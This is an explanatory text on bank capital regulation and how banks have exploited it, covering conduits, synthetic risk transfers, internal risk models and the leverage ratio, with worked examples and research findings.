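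The run started on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the rate conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. By December, outstanding paper had dropped to $833 billion. Conduits with credit guarantees and those with liquidity guarantees lost funding at similar rates, while conduits with weaker guarantees lost much more. Investors evidently saw little difference between credit and liquidity guarantees, although regulators had treated them as opposites.

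Investors turned out to be right. By the end of 2008, no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted on its paper. Defaults reached 7.4 percent of paper with extendible guarantees and 16.6 percent of paper from structured investment vehicles, but 97.5 percent of all paper avoided default. If conduit assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, including $52 billion to $154 billion at commercial banks, and outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. The loss rates are assumed because few banks published actual ones, but the split between sponsors and investors depends little on them.

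Share prices moved the same way. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with none. Sachsen Landesbank could not honor its guarantees and needed a bailout on August 17. According to the Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026), some banks took assets back or lent to vehicles when they had no legal duty to do so, presumably to protect their reputations. Even a regulator who had read every contract would have underestimated how much these banks could lose.

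### Credit ratings and AIG's swaps

Conduits exploited a distinction between two kinds of promise, but banks could also exploit the risk weights on the securities themselves. From Basel II onward, a securitization tranche's weight usually depended on its credit rating. Efing's (2016) slides, *Arbitraging the Basel Securitization Framework*, list weights of 12 percent for AAA, 15 percent for AA and 20 percent for A. With a capital requirement of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, a bank needed 0.96 of capital for every 100 of AAA securities. Investors demanded higher yields on some AAA securities than on others because they did not think all of them were equally safe.

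When two assets have the same risk weight, a bank that ranks assets by margin per unit of weight buys the one with the higher margin. Using records of what individual German banks held, Efing found that banks with little capital to spare systematically bought the securities with the highest yields and the worst-performing collateral within a single risk weight. Banks with ample capital did not. In the 2015 version of the study, the constrained banks' purchases earned up to four times as much per unit of required capital as those of well-capitalized banks. The constrained banks did this without breaking any rule or needing new contracts, by reading market prices more closely than the regulators did.

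American International Group (AIG), an insurer, sold banks a different way to lower a risk weight. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if specified debts default. AIG's annual report for 2007 listed $527 billion of swaps on the safest tranches of loan pools and securities, about $379 billion of it for banks, mainly in Europe, that wanted capital relief. Under the 1988 Accord, a loan guaranteed by a bank in an OECD country took the guarantor's 20 percent risk weight, and AIG could sell such protection through a French bank it owned. The capital requirement on each $100 of covered company loans dropped from $8 to $1.60.

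The tranches that these swaps covered were so safe that they had little risk to transfer. The trade could be defended because 8 percent was far too much capital for such a tranche. But the bank also kept the riskier tranches unless it sold them elsewhere, and its capital relief now depended on AIG's promise. The 20 percent risk weight was based on the assumption that AIG could pay. AIG came close to failing in September 2008. Most of the damage came from other swaps, on securities tied to mortgages, but the European banks' protection survived only because the US government rescued the company.

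### Patches by form and by substance

Regulators repeatedly fixed flaws in these rules, before and after the crisis. Fixes that made the requirement depend on who would lose money if the loans went bad generally worked better than fixes that changed the treatment of a particular kind of contract.

The US recourse rule of November 2001 treated a bank's guarantee of a pool's first losses much like a first-loss piece that the bank had kept, so banks could no longer use remote origination to cut the capital required for 3 units of first losses to 0.24. It also required a unit of capital for each unit of first-loss interest that a bank kept from its own securitizations. A bank can't gain from relabeling a promise if the capital requirement equals the most the bank can lose on it. But the rule also based the risk weights of other tranches on credit ratings, which gave American banks the opportunity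 for arbitrage that Efing later documented in Germany.

The 2004 conduit rule kept the distinction between liquidity and credit guarantees, but raised the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees from zero to a tenth of what the same loans needed on the balance sheet. Basel II raised it to a fifth for banks using the standardized approach. Basel 2.5, a package of emergency repairs from July 2009, raised it to half and increased the weights on securitizations of other securitizations. For a conduit with 100 of company loans, the requirement thus went from 0 to 0.8, 1.6 and finally 4, compared with 8 on the balance sheet. Each step made the arbitrage less profitable, but banks could still lower their capital requirement by calling a credit guarantee a liquidity guarantee.

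The 2003 accounting rule targeted the right thing, who bears the loss, but failed because it used average loss as a proxy. The danger to banks lay in rare, very large losses, so a bank could transfer the average loss to someone else at little cost and keep the danger. In 2009 the accounting board replaced this calculation with a broader judgment, requiring a company to consolidate a vehicle if it directs the vehicle's main activities and could bear significant losses or gains from it. US bank regulators dropped their 2004 exemption in January 2010. From then on, a bank that ran a conduit and backed it generally had to hold capital as if it owned the assets.

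It is hard to say how much arbitrage these later repairs prevented, because the run had already destroyed much of the conduit market. Spain and Portugal offer better evidence, since their rule was in force during the boom and stopped conduits. A bank there could not lower its capital requirement by rewording its guarantee. The US exemption of 2004 shows how a sound principle can fail under political pressure, because accountants had identified the risk and bank regulators chose to disregard it.

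Risk retention rules discourage careless lending. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the bank or another eligible party must keep an economic interest of at least 5 percent in a securitization, so that whoever makes the loans loses money if they go bad. The rules do not ensure that the bank has enough capital for the part it keeps, and banks that used conduits kept too much of the risk. European regulators therefore also apply a significant risk transfer test, which a bank must pass before a securitization can lower its capital requirement.

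These tests differ by country. The Basel Committee reports that a European or British bank that buys protection on a middle tranche must transfer at least half of that tranche's risk-weighted assets to a third party. If it buys protection on the first losses, the share is usually 80 percent. Canada requires the whole deal to cut risk-weighted assets by at least 60 percent, and the United States sets no minimum. Supervisors can also reduce or refuse the capital relief if they think it exceeds the risk transferred.

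### Synthetic risk transfers

The tests now matter most for synthetic risk transfers, or SRTs. In an SRT, the bank keeps the loans and pays investors to take some of the losses. SRTs began in the 1990s, collapsed after the crisis and later returned in a simpler form. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that they covered almost €800 billion of loans at the end of 2024.

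In an example from the Basel Committee, a bank has €2 billion of loans with a risk weight of 55 percent, which require €88 million of capital at 8 percent. The bank keeps the first 1 percent of losses, pays investors to take the next 8 percent, and keeps any losses beyond that.

| Tranche | Size | Risk weight after the deal | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First losses, kept | €20 million | 1,250% | €20 million |
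| Middle, transferred | €160 million | 0% | 0 |
| Senior, kept | €1,820 million | 15% | €21.8 million |

The requirement falls to €41.8 million. A weight of 1,250 percent means the bank holds a euro of capital for every euro of first losses it has kept, because 8 percent of 1,250 percent is 100 percent. The weight on the senior tranche cannot go below 15 percent, however safe the tranche appears. In 2007 a bank could have kept nearly all of the losses on such a pool with almost no capital. In this example it has to give up a thick slice of them and hold full capital against the thin slice at the bottom.

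The people who arrange these deals are open about their purpose. In an August paper making the case for synthetic deals, the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers (IACPM, 2026) describes funding and capital as separate constraints that a bank can optimize independently, by raising money wherever it is cheapest and using targeted risk transfer to lower its capital requirement.

There is a good case that SRTs really do move risk off the bank. In most of them, investors post cash or safe securities upfront to cover everything they might owe, so the bank, unlike AIG's customers, does not depend on a promise to pay. Investors usually hold the position until the deal ends. Capital relief averaged about 0.43 percent of risk-weighted assets at 44 banks that used SRTs, which is small next to the average core equity of 14 to 16 percent at banks in Canada, the European Union and the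 United Kingdom. The Basel Committee concluded in February 2026 that recent deals appear more prudent than securitizations before the crisis. They have also come through several bouts of market turbulence, but have not yet been through a long downturn with heavy loan losses.

### What banks do with the relief

Genuine risk transfer can still leave a bank with less capital for its risks. *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?* (Osberghaus and Schepens, 2026) explains this with two equally risky loans of €100 each. Loan A has a risk weight of 40 percent and loan B one of 60 percent, and the bank has €10 of capital, exactly 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The bank transfers the risk of loan B to investors, with full capital relief for simplicity, and uses the freed capital to lend another €150 at a weight of 40 percent. Its official ratio is 10 percent again, but its €10 of capital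 now covers €250 of risky loans instead of €200. The investors really did take on the risk of loan B, but the bank is now exposed only to loans whose risk weight is too low.

Osberghaus and Schepens found this pattern in euro area credit register data on 351 SRTs from 2018 to 2024, which covered €187 billion of company loans. To separate the effect of risk weights from that of risk itself, they used a European discount on the weights for loans to small and medium-sized firms. The discount ends when a firm's yearly revenue passes €50 million, so the weight jumps there although the firm is hardly any riskier. Raising the weight by 15 percentage points, about the size of the jump, made banks up to 70 percent more likely to transfer a loan's risk. After these transfers, banks lent more and their ratios of capital to total assets fell, but their risk-weighted capital ratios did not change.

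The measured effect is small so far: the researchers estimate that choosing loans around this one discount saved the median bank an extra 3 percent of capital in 2023. They consider this a lower bound because other weights are probably wrong by more. Tests of significant risk transfer can't detect the problem because each test covers only one pool, and each pool may pass. The shortfall appears in the loans the bank keeps and the new ones it makes.

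Banks also seem to watch borrowers less closely once investors bear the losses. Osberghaus and Schepens measured how often a bank updated its estimate of a firm's chance of default, compared with other banks lending to the same firm. After an SRT, updates became less frequent, by 12 to 25 percent according to the paper's introduction and 15 to 30 percent according to its summary. They fell by as much as 70 percent when the bank had transferred its whole exposure to the firm. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* plays down the danger, arguing that banks keep the senior tranche and must go on dealing with the same investors. Updates slowed even though both give banks a reason to care about losses.

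### How the risk can return

Transferred risk can return to the banking system if banks lend to the investors. Many SRT investors are private credit funds, which use money from pension funds and other institutions to make or buy loans outside the banking system. A fund can borrow from a bank against its SRT securities, its other assets, or its investors' commitments to supply cash. If the SRT then loses enough money, the fund may be unable to repay, and the bank takes part of the loss. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, calls such chains "circles of risk".

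The lender is usually a different bank from the one that issued the SRT, so each bank may look safe to its own supervisor. The Bank for International Settlements article describes reports of European and Japanese banks that transfer risk to American hedge funds and private credit funds while also lending to some of them. In other deals, some of the loans that the SRT covers are to companies that the investing fund owns. If such a fund gets into trouble, those companies may weaken along with the protection it sold.

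Osberghaus and Schepens found that banks were about 60 percent more likely to sell an SRT to an investor they also lent to. Investors' bank debt rose in the five months before a purchase. If all of that increase paid for the SRT, bank credit covered 26 percent of the purchase price on average. The loans to an investor required about €230,000 of bank capital on average, while the deal freed around €5 million. These estimates rest on few observations and leave out loans from banks outside the euro area.

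How much banks lend to SRT investors matters a good deal, but nobody has measured it well. Osberghaus and Schepens put bank loans at only 4 percent of these investors' assets in one passage and about 7 percent in another. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* roughly estimates all borrowing against SRTs at €10 billion. British supervisors, after talking to a group of large banks, linked such financing to about a tenth of the global market. They also found that some of the lending banks had recognized collateral imprudently and might hold too little capital against these loans. Lenders protect themselves by lending much less than the securities are worth. The Basel Committee puts the discount at 26 to 55 percent, so an SRT investor would have to suffer large losses before its bank lost anything.

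On present evidence, most of the risk in a funded SRT leaves the bank that issues it, and a modest part returns to other banks. That is a great improvement on the conduits, where nearly all of it stayed. But stricter tests that require a bank to transfer more risk may attract buyers who are less able to bear it. US rules lead banks to sell thicker tranches, often the first 12.5 percent of losses, to get the most capital relief. A thick tranche earns investors less per dollar because much of it is unlikely to suffer losses, and some investors borrow to raise their return. Osberghaus and Schepens found that European deals with thicker tranches tended to have investors with more debt, as well as riskier loans.

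### Do tighter rules push lending out of the banks?

*Courting Crisis* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Kress and the hosts of the *Money and Banking* blog, reports that banks' share of lending to American households and businesses has been broadly stable since 2000, and that it rose between 2011 and 2016 while regulators were raising capital requirements. The commentary uses this evidence to reject an argument bankers often make, that strict capital rules drive lending to firms the rules don't cover, where regulators see less and can do less. It opposes the US proposals of March 2026, which among other things would favor more kinds of securitization than Basel III does.

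This is a fair answer to the claim that higher requirements cause a general flight from the banks, but it answers narrower claims less well. Those were also years of recovery from a crisis that had crippled many of the banks' competitors, which could have raised the banks' share under any rules. Figures on who holds loans also don't show where the risk goes, because a loan covered by an SRT still counts as bank lending even if a credit fund would take most of the losses. At the level of single loans, the jump at €50 million of revenue shows that higher weights do push risk toward outside investors. The Bank for International Settlements article likewise lists Basel III's higher requirements among the reasons for the SRT market's growth.

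Whether this migration does harm depends on who ends up with the risk. Kress and his co-authors argue that society may gain if risk moves from a large, heavily indebted bank to a supervised investor with little debt. A pension fund can lose money on an SRT, but it does not face a run by depositors. If the new holder is dangerous, Kress and his co-authors would extend regulation to it instead of loosening the rules for banks, under the slogan "same function, same risks, same regulation".

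Regulators can follow that advice only if they can tell who performs the function. In 2007 the conduits were legally separate from the banks, but the banks still bore the risk. Spanish and Portuguese regulators dealt with this by requiring the bank that gave the guarantee to hold capital. With SRTs and private credit, the risk may pass to a fund that borrows from a bank in another country and that neither bank's supervisor oversees. The euro area's credit register records SRTs on company loans, most of the investors in them, and euro area banks' loans to those investors. But there is no global register, and countries lack consistent reporting rules for these deals, so a regulator who wants to base capital requirements on who finally bears the loss may be unable to trace it across borders.

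## When banks measure their own risk: internal models

The arbitrage described so far exploited the gap between a regulator's crude risk weight and what the bank knew about its own loans. Basel II tried to close that gap by letting large banks use their own risk estimates in the formula. A bank with an approved internal model can therefore lower its capital requirement by lowering its estimate of a loan's risk, without moving the loan.

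### Why regulators turned to the banks

By the time regulators were negotiating Basel II, few defended the 1988 weights. Ward (2002), a former bank supervisor, wrote in *The Supervisory Approach* that sophisticated banks could publish more or less any capital ratio they liked. More detailed rules seemed unlikely to solve the problem, because banking is complicated and any new formula would also go out of date. The 1996 charge for market risk had set a precedent for using banks' own estimates instead.

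The Basel Committee also wanted to encourage banks to adopt the more advanced methods, so it offered lower capital requirements to those that did. It therefore intended risk weights to fall somewhat at the banks that switched.

Ward thought the plan rested on an "essentially ideological belief" that banks can measure their risks. His main objection was that even a bank that measured its risk perfectly would want too little capital, since outsiders share its losses. Self-measurement therefore needs penalties for excessive risk, and Ward judged the existing ones too weak. He also pointed out that risk depends partly on how banks behave together, so what protects one bank may not protect the system. Because approving a model is a matter of judgment, no country could easily check how strictly another was doing it.

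Ward contrasted the Committee's plan with the economist Arturo Estrella's proposal for a simple minimum requirement that any auditor could recalculate. The bank's own estimate would be the starting point for a separate discussion with its supervisor about how much more capital it needed. Estrella warned that merging the minimum and the bank's estimate could backfire, but Basel II went a long way toward merging them.

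### The internal ratings formula

Under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, three estimates describe each loan. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover. The exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that point. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss, an ordinary cost of lending that the bank should cover from its income and provisions. Capital is for losses beyond that. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula for company loans:

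K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

K is the capital required per unit of exposure. The risk weight is 12.5 times K, so 8 percent of the risk weight equals K. N is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse.

In the model behind the formula, a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes, and G(PD) gives that threshold. The correlation R measures how much of any change in the company's value comes from the state of the economy. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, and N gives the company's chance of default in such a year. Subtracting PD removes the expected loss, and the maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans.

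The Committee, rather than the banks, fixed the confidence level at 99.9 percent and set R for companies between 12 and 24 percent. R is lower for weaker firms, which more often fail for reasons specific to them, and smaller firms get a further reduction. In the foundation version, a bank estimates only PD, and regulators supply LGD and the exposure. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all three.

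A confidence level of 99.9 percent means that losses should exceed a bank's capital once in a thousand years on average. The Committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. That margin works well against honest errors, which fall in both directions and partly cancel out, but a bank that always underestimates its risk uses the margin up.

The Committee's table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) shows how much a bank's estimate affects the risk weight of a loan. The calculation below reproduces two of its entries for a loan of 100 to a large company with an LGD of 45 percent and a maturity of two and a half years.

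| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| After subtracting PD | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Multiplied by LGD, on a loan of 100 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Capital required, after the maturity adjustment | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |

Halving the estimated PD cuts the capital requirement by about a quarter. A given reduction in PD matters most for safe borrowers. Half a percentage point off the PD lowers the risk weight by 23 points for a borrower at 1 percent, but by only 6 points for a borrower at 3 percent. The requirement is proportional to LGD, so a mortgage with a PD of 1 percent has a risk weight of 56 percent if the bank expects to lose 45 percent in a default, and 31 percent if it expects to lose 25 percent. A newer table from the Saudi central bank, SAMA's *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based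 (IRB) Approach* (2022), assumes an LGD of 40 percent for company loans. This lowers their risk weights to 82 percent at a PD of 1 percent and 62 percent at a PD of 0.5 percent, so halving the PD still saves about a quarter of the capital.

### How a model can flatter

Supervisors approve each model, but the bank makes many choices in producing its estimates, including which data to use. Suppose that 0.5 percent of a bank's corporate borrowers default in each of eight good years, and 3 percent in each of two recession years. The average over the decade is 1 percent. If the bank decides that the recession years no longer represent its business and drops them, the average falls to 0.5 percent, and the capital required for a loan of 100 falls from 7.4 to 5.6. The decision might be right if the bank has stopped lending to the kind of company that failed.

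Banks also choose the methods they use to model market risk. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these methods by hand and found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period over which the bank measured losses, and the length of the price history. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk, although their actual market risk was higher.

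A bank can also profit from choosing which portfolios to model. In the Committee's table, a company loan reaches a risk weight of 100 percent at a PD of about 1.3 percent. Under Basel II's standardized approach, a loan to an unrated company has a weight of 100 percent whatever its PD. So a bank saves capital by modeling its safer borrowers first and leaving the riskier ones under the standardized approach for as long as the supervisor allows. Its total requirement will then be too low even if every estimate is accurate.

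Finally, staff can understate risk when capital is short. They may delay downgrading a borrower, or settle a doubtful case in the bank's favor, without changing the model. This does not appear in the model's documentation, so researchers have looked for it in the results.

### One company, two rules

Germany's adoption of Basel II in 2007 came close to an experiment, because banks moved their loans to internal models one portfolio at a time, over several years. During the transition they estimated PDs both for portfolios that had moved and for those still waiting, but the estimates affected capital only for the portfolios that had moved. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) compared the two groups using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use models, but those 45 accounted for about half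 of the loans. The table covers them from 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans under internal models | Loans still under the standardized approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49% | 62% |
| Average loss rate | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The risk estimates that determined capital requirements were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans assessed with internal models lost about as much money as other loans, yet banks held a fifth less capital against them. Banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that someone at the bank knew they were risky.

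The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so the researchers also looked at companies that had loans in both. Such a company has one probability of default, whatever the terms of each loan. Estimates for the same company in the same year were still 22 to 45 percent lower on the loans where they counted toward capital, and those loans still had higher interest rates. For a borrower whose true PD was 1 percent, understating it by that much would cut the risk weight by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

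Banks had to agree with their supervisor years in advance on the order in which portfolios would move to models, and could not pick out individual loans or move a portfolio back. They generally started where they had the best data, which should have made the estimates under models more accurate. For loans still awaiting approval for model use, the estimates ran slightly above actual defaults after 2008, but the average error was not statistically different from zero, so there is little evidence that banks exaggerated the risk of those loans. Banks apparently measured default risk fairly well while their estimates had no effect on their capital.

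The best evidence that capital was the motive is that the underestimation was concentrated among safe borrowers, where the formula makes a lower PD save the most capital. For companies with above-average PDs, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of loans. Risk weights also matched losses less well under the advanced version, which lets the bank estimate more of the inputs. In the study's 2022 published version, Behn and colleagues added that banks with more to gain underreported more.

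The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the register does not record them. The researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A bank might also charge a higher rate because it faces little competition, rather than because the loan is riskier.

### Weak banks report less risk

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) looks beyond Germany, at 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's model, the ratio of the bank's risk-weighted assets to its total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5 percent. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio from 10.6 to 11.2 percent with no new capital.

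Such a fall could be innocent if banks had moved into safer assets, measured risk better than the old weights did, or made honest mistakes. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested each explanation. When they controlled for the types of loans banks held, the average effect lost its statistical significance, though the sample had also shrunk to 148 yearly observations. The effect remained among banks with little capital. It was smaller in countries with strict external audits and larger where one supervisor oversaw many banks that used models. There is no obvious reason why honest mistakes would follow that pattern.

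Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those without approved models, as it should have. It did not rise at those with approved models, and it fell at the weakly capitalized ones among them.

### Many banks, one borrower

Regulators have also tested models by giving many banks the same hypothetical portfolio and comparing the results. In the Basel Committee's 2013 trading exercise, the capital that banks calculated for one diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. A parallel exercise on ordinary lending covered 32 banks. If each bank had used the group's typical estimates, most capital ratios would have moved by less than 1 percentage point from a benchmark of 10 percent, but a few would have moved by about 2 points. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real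 differences in what they held.

These exercises measure how much banks disagree, but not why. Banks also know that regulators are watching, and may answer more carefully than usual. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used real loans instead. Groups of banks, called syndicates, often share large American loans, and US regulators collect each bank's estimates for the same loan. The study covered 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's PDs were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69 percent above it.

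The low estimates tended to come from banks with little capital. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower had PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with little capital and those with ample capital reached about 1 percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third. Reverse causation would have produced the opposite pattern, since a low PD makes a bank's capital ratio look higher.

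The link between low capital and low risk estimates persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because banks with little capital are bolder and really do see less danger. The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. The PDs of weakly capitalized banks also explained less of the interest rates those banks set, so the banks were apparently pricing loans on information that they had left out of their reports. The study compares banks only with one another, so it doesn't show whose estimates were closest to the truth.

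More recent American evidence is more favorable to the banks. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026), in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that the gap between the highest and lowest PD in a syndicate was typically 0.51 percentage points, nearly as large as the typical PD. Much of this gap came from stable differences in method. In transportation, for example, some banks gave a borrower's profitability about four times as much weight as others did. Banks that had known a borrower longer reported lower PDs, but banks short of capital did not report systematically different ones. Loans on which banks disagreed more carried higher interest rates, and the more pessimistic banks were more likely to leave the syndicate, so reported PDs at least partly reflect beliefs that banks act on.

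Jin and colleagues conclude that information explains more of the disagreement than incentives do, though they do not rule out bias. Both studies may be right about the periods they cover. Large US banks now also have to meet a requirement based on standardized weights. When it is higher than the requirement based on their own models, understating PDs does not reduce the capital they must hold.

### Trading losses and the London Whale

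Estimates of trading risk are easier to check than PDs because the results arrive daily. For capital purposes, a bank's value at risk is the loss it expects to exceed on 1 percent of trading days. An accurate model should therefore produce two or three exceptions, days with a larger loss, in a year of 250 trading days. In *The strategic underreporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted exceptions at banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. In the study's first draft, from 2014, they found three times as many after a fall of one standard deviation.

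A sudden rise in market volatility could produce the same pattern, because it both erodes equity and makes models underestimate risk. The effect was in fact largest when the whole financial system was under stress. To separate volatility from the incentive to save capital, the researchers used a jump that the Basel rules create in the expected benefit of underreporting. The results supported a link between underreporting and saving capital. Whatever the mix of causes, banks' reports of their own risk were least informative during systemic stress, when regulators most needed them.

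JPMorgan Chase's losses of 2012 show how a bank can arrive at such a number. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held credit derivative positions so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Managers had also told the office to reduce the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, but selling the positions would have been expensive. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new value-at-risk model developed by one of the office's own analysts. This halved the office's reported figure from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach. Over the first quarter the traders tripled the portfolio to $157 billion.

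The bank's internal investigation later found that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied figures between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error probably halved the model's measure of volatility. The bank's reviewers had approved the model under time pressure, with little testing against past results. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses reached at least $6.2 billion.

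The spreadsheet error seems to have been an accident, but it went uncorrected partly because the office needed a lower risk figure and nobody there had a reason to question one. If the error had doubled the reported risk instead, someone would probably have caught it within a week.

### Was it deliberate?

The banks' errors in these studies are very unlikely to have been random. Underestimates of risk were most common where a low estimate saved the most capital, at banks that most needed to save it, and under supervisors with the least time to check. Several studies also found signs in interest rates that banks knew more about their risks than they reported.

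None of this shows what anyone intended, and Mariathasan and Merrouche say that they infer motives from their consequences. The findings also conflict. Behn and colleagues found more underestimation for safe borrowers and read it as a sign of capital saving, because the formula is steepest there. Plosser and Santos found more for risky borrowers and also read it as a sign of capital saving, because a risky borrower's PD has to fall further to save the same amount. Different measures and countries may explain part of the conflict. But because the theory can explain either result, each result supports it less.

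A loan's interest rate and its PD may also imply different levels of risk because different departments set them, one using a loan officer's impressions and the other using company accounts. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, but it would not explain why the PDs were more accurate when they had no effect on capital.

A bank's risk estimates can also be biased without anyone being dishonest. Suppose its analysts build five defensible models whose errors are random, and a committee adopts the one that gives the lowest capital requirement. That requirement will tend to be too low, even though every analyst was honest. Punishing false statements wouldn't prevent this, but requiring the bank to disclose the rejected models would help. A company that assesses the dangers of its own AI system could introduce the same bias by choosing the most favorable of several honest assessments.

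### The case for keeping the models

The flat 100 percent weight that internal models replaced was also badly wrong. In the Committee's table, the risk weight for a large company runs from 14 percent at a PD of 0.03 percent to 238 percent at a PD of 20 percent. A model that understates every PD by a third would still rank these borrowers correctly, and a bank using it would have less reason to favor the weakest ones than under the flat weight. Behn and colleagues found that banks with models increased their lending more to companies with lower estimated PDs.

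Banks also had to improve their risk management to qualify. The Basel rules, which the BIS publishes, set conditions on how a bank governs and validates its models and uses the ratings in its own business. Capital ratios based on these weights also gave some information about which banks were likely to fail. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2020) found that among banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than a plain leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low, but the plain ratio was more reliable when that risk was high.

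The European Central Bank made the most thorough official check, carrying out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021. It recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings, and its corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12 percent for the models it examined. Some of that increase came from stricter standards, so it does not measure past underreporting exactly. The bank concluded that banks could go on using their models, in some cases with limits. An average correction of 12 percent suggests that the models were flawed but far from worthless, though the errors tended to favor the banks and took five years of inspections to correct.

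The German results suggest that banks can measure risk well, but that their estimates get worse once capital depends on them. That favors Estrella's original proposal, in which supervisors use the estimates as information and a simpler rule sets the minimum. If the estimates are used in the capital formula, regulators need a way to penalize banks for low estimates that turn out to be wrong. Colliard (2015) calls this a "hidden model" problem, because the bank chooses among models that the regulator cannot judge. He recommends penalizing banks that reported low risk weights and then suffered abnormal losses.

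Regulators already do this for trading models. If a bank has too many exceptions in a year, it must multiply its value at risk by a larger number to get its capital requirement. Colliard warns that the method needs changes when the uncertainty is about rare, extreme losses. The method is also harder to apply to ordinary lending, because defaults cluster in bad years. Under the Committee's own formula, a large portfolio with a true PD of 1 percent will have a default rate below 0.5 percent in about half of all years. In those years, a bank that reported a PD of 0.5 percent would look accurate or even cautious.

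## Limits that ignore risk: the leverage ratio

A regulator who cannot tell in time whether a bank's risk estimates are honest can set a limit that does not use them. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposure, with no adjustment for how risky each exposure is. Basel III sets the minimum at 3 percent, so a bank may have at most about $33 of exposure for each dollar of capital. Only Tier 1 capital counts, mainly equity and disclosed reserves. Exposure includes balance-sheet assets, derivatives, and many promises that could turn into loans.

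The leverage ratio deliberately ignores risk, the flaw that turned US regulators against plain ratios in the 1980s. This time the Basel Committee kept the risk-weighted requirement and added the leverage ratio beside it, so banks must meet both. The required leverage ratio is not demanding. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) reports that the largest European banks entered the crisis with median leverage of around 33 times their common equity, and that some had reached 50 times.

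### Two limits on one bank

Take the earlier bank with capital of 8, which chose between risky loans (a margin of 2 percent and a risk weight of 100 percent) and top-rated securities (0.3 percent and 7 percent). A leverage ratio of 3 percent caps its total assets at about 267, so its choice now has to satisfy two conditions:

loans + securities ≤ 267

loans + 0.07 × securities ≤ 100

The bank earns most by using both allowances in full, with about 179 of securities and 87 of loans. The last row of the table shows the bank's total risk, in units of risky loans, if the securities are really 20 percent as risky as the loans. Capital of 8 is meant to cover 100 such units.

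| | Risk-weighted limit only | Leverage ratio only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky loans | 0 | 267 | 87 |
| Top-rated securities | 1,429 | 0 | 179 |
| Yearly income | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 0.56% | 3% | 3% |
| True risk, if the securities are 20% as risky as loans | 286 | 267 | 123 |

Either limit alone lets the bank take far too much risk. If only the risk-weighted limit applies, the bank can hold 1,429 of securities whose weights are too low, and if only the leverage ratio applies, it can hold 267 of the riskiest loans available. Each of these portfolios breaks the other limit, so when both apply, the bank can exploit each only a little.

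The leverage ratio also limits the damage from a very bad risk weight. A weight near zero would otherwise let a bank hold an almost unlimited amount of the asset, but the leverage ratio caps the bank's total assets at 267 however wrong the weight is.

The drawback of this protection is that the bank now makes risky loans, which it did not do before. At the leverage limit, swapping one unit of securities for one unit of loans adds 1.7 percent a year in income and leaves the leverage requirement unchanged, so the bank keeps swapping until it reaches the risk-weighted limit.

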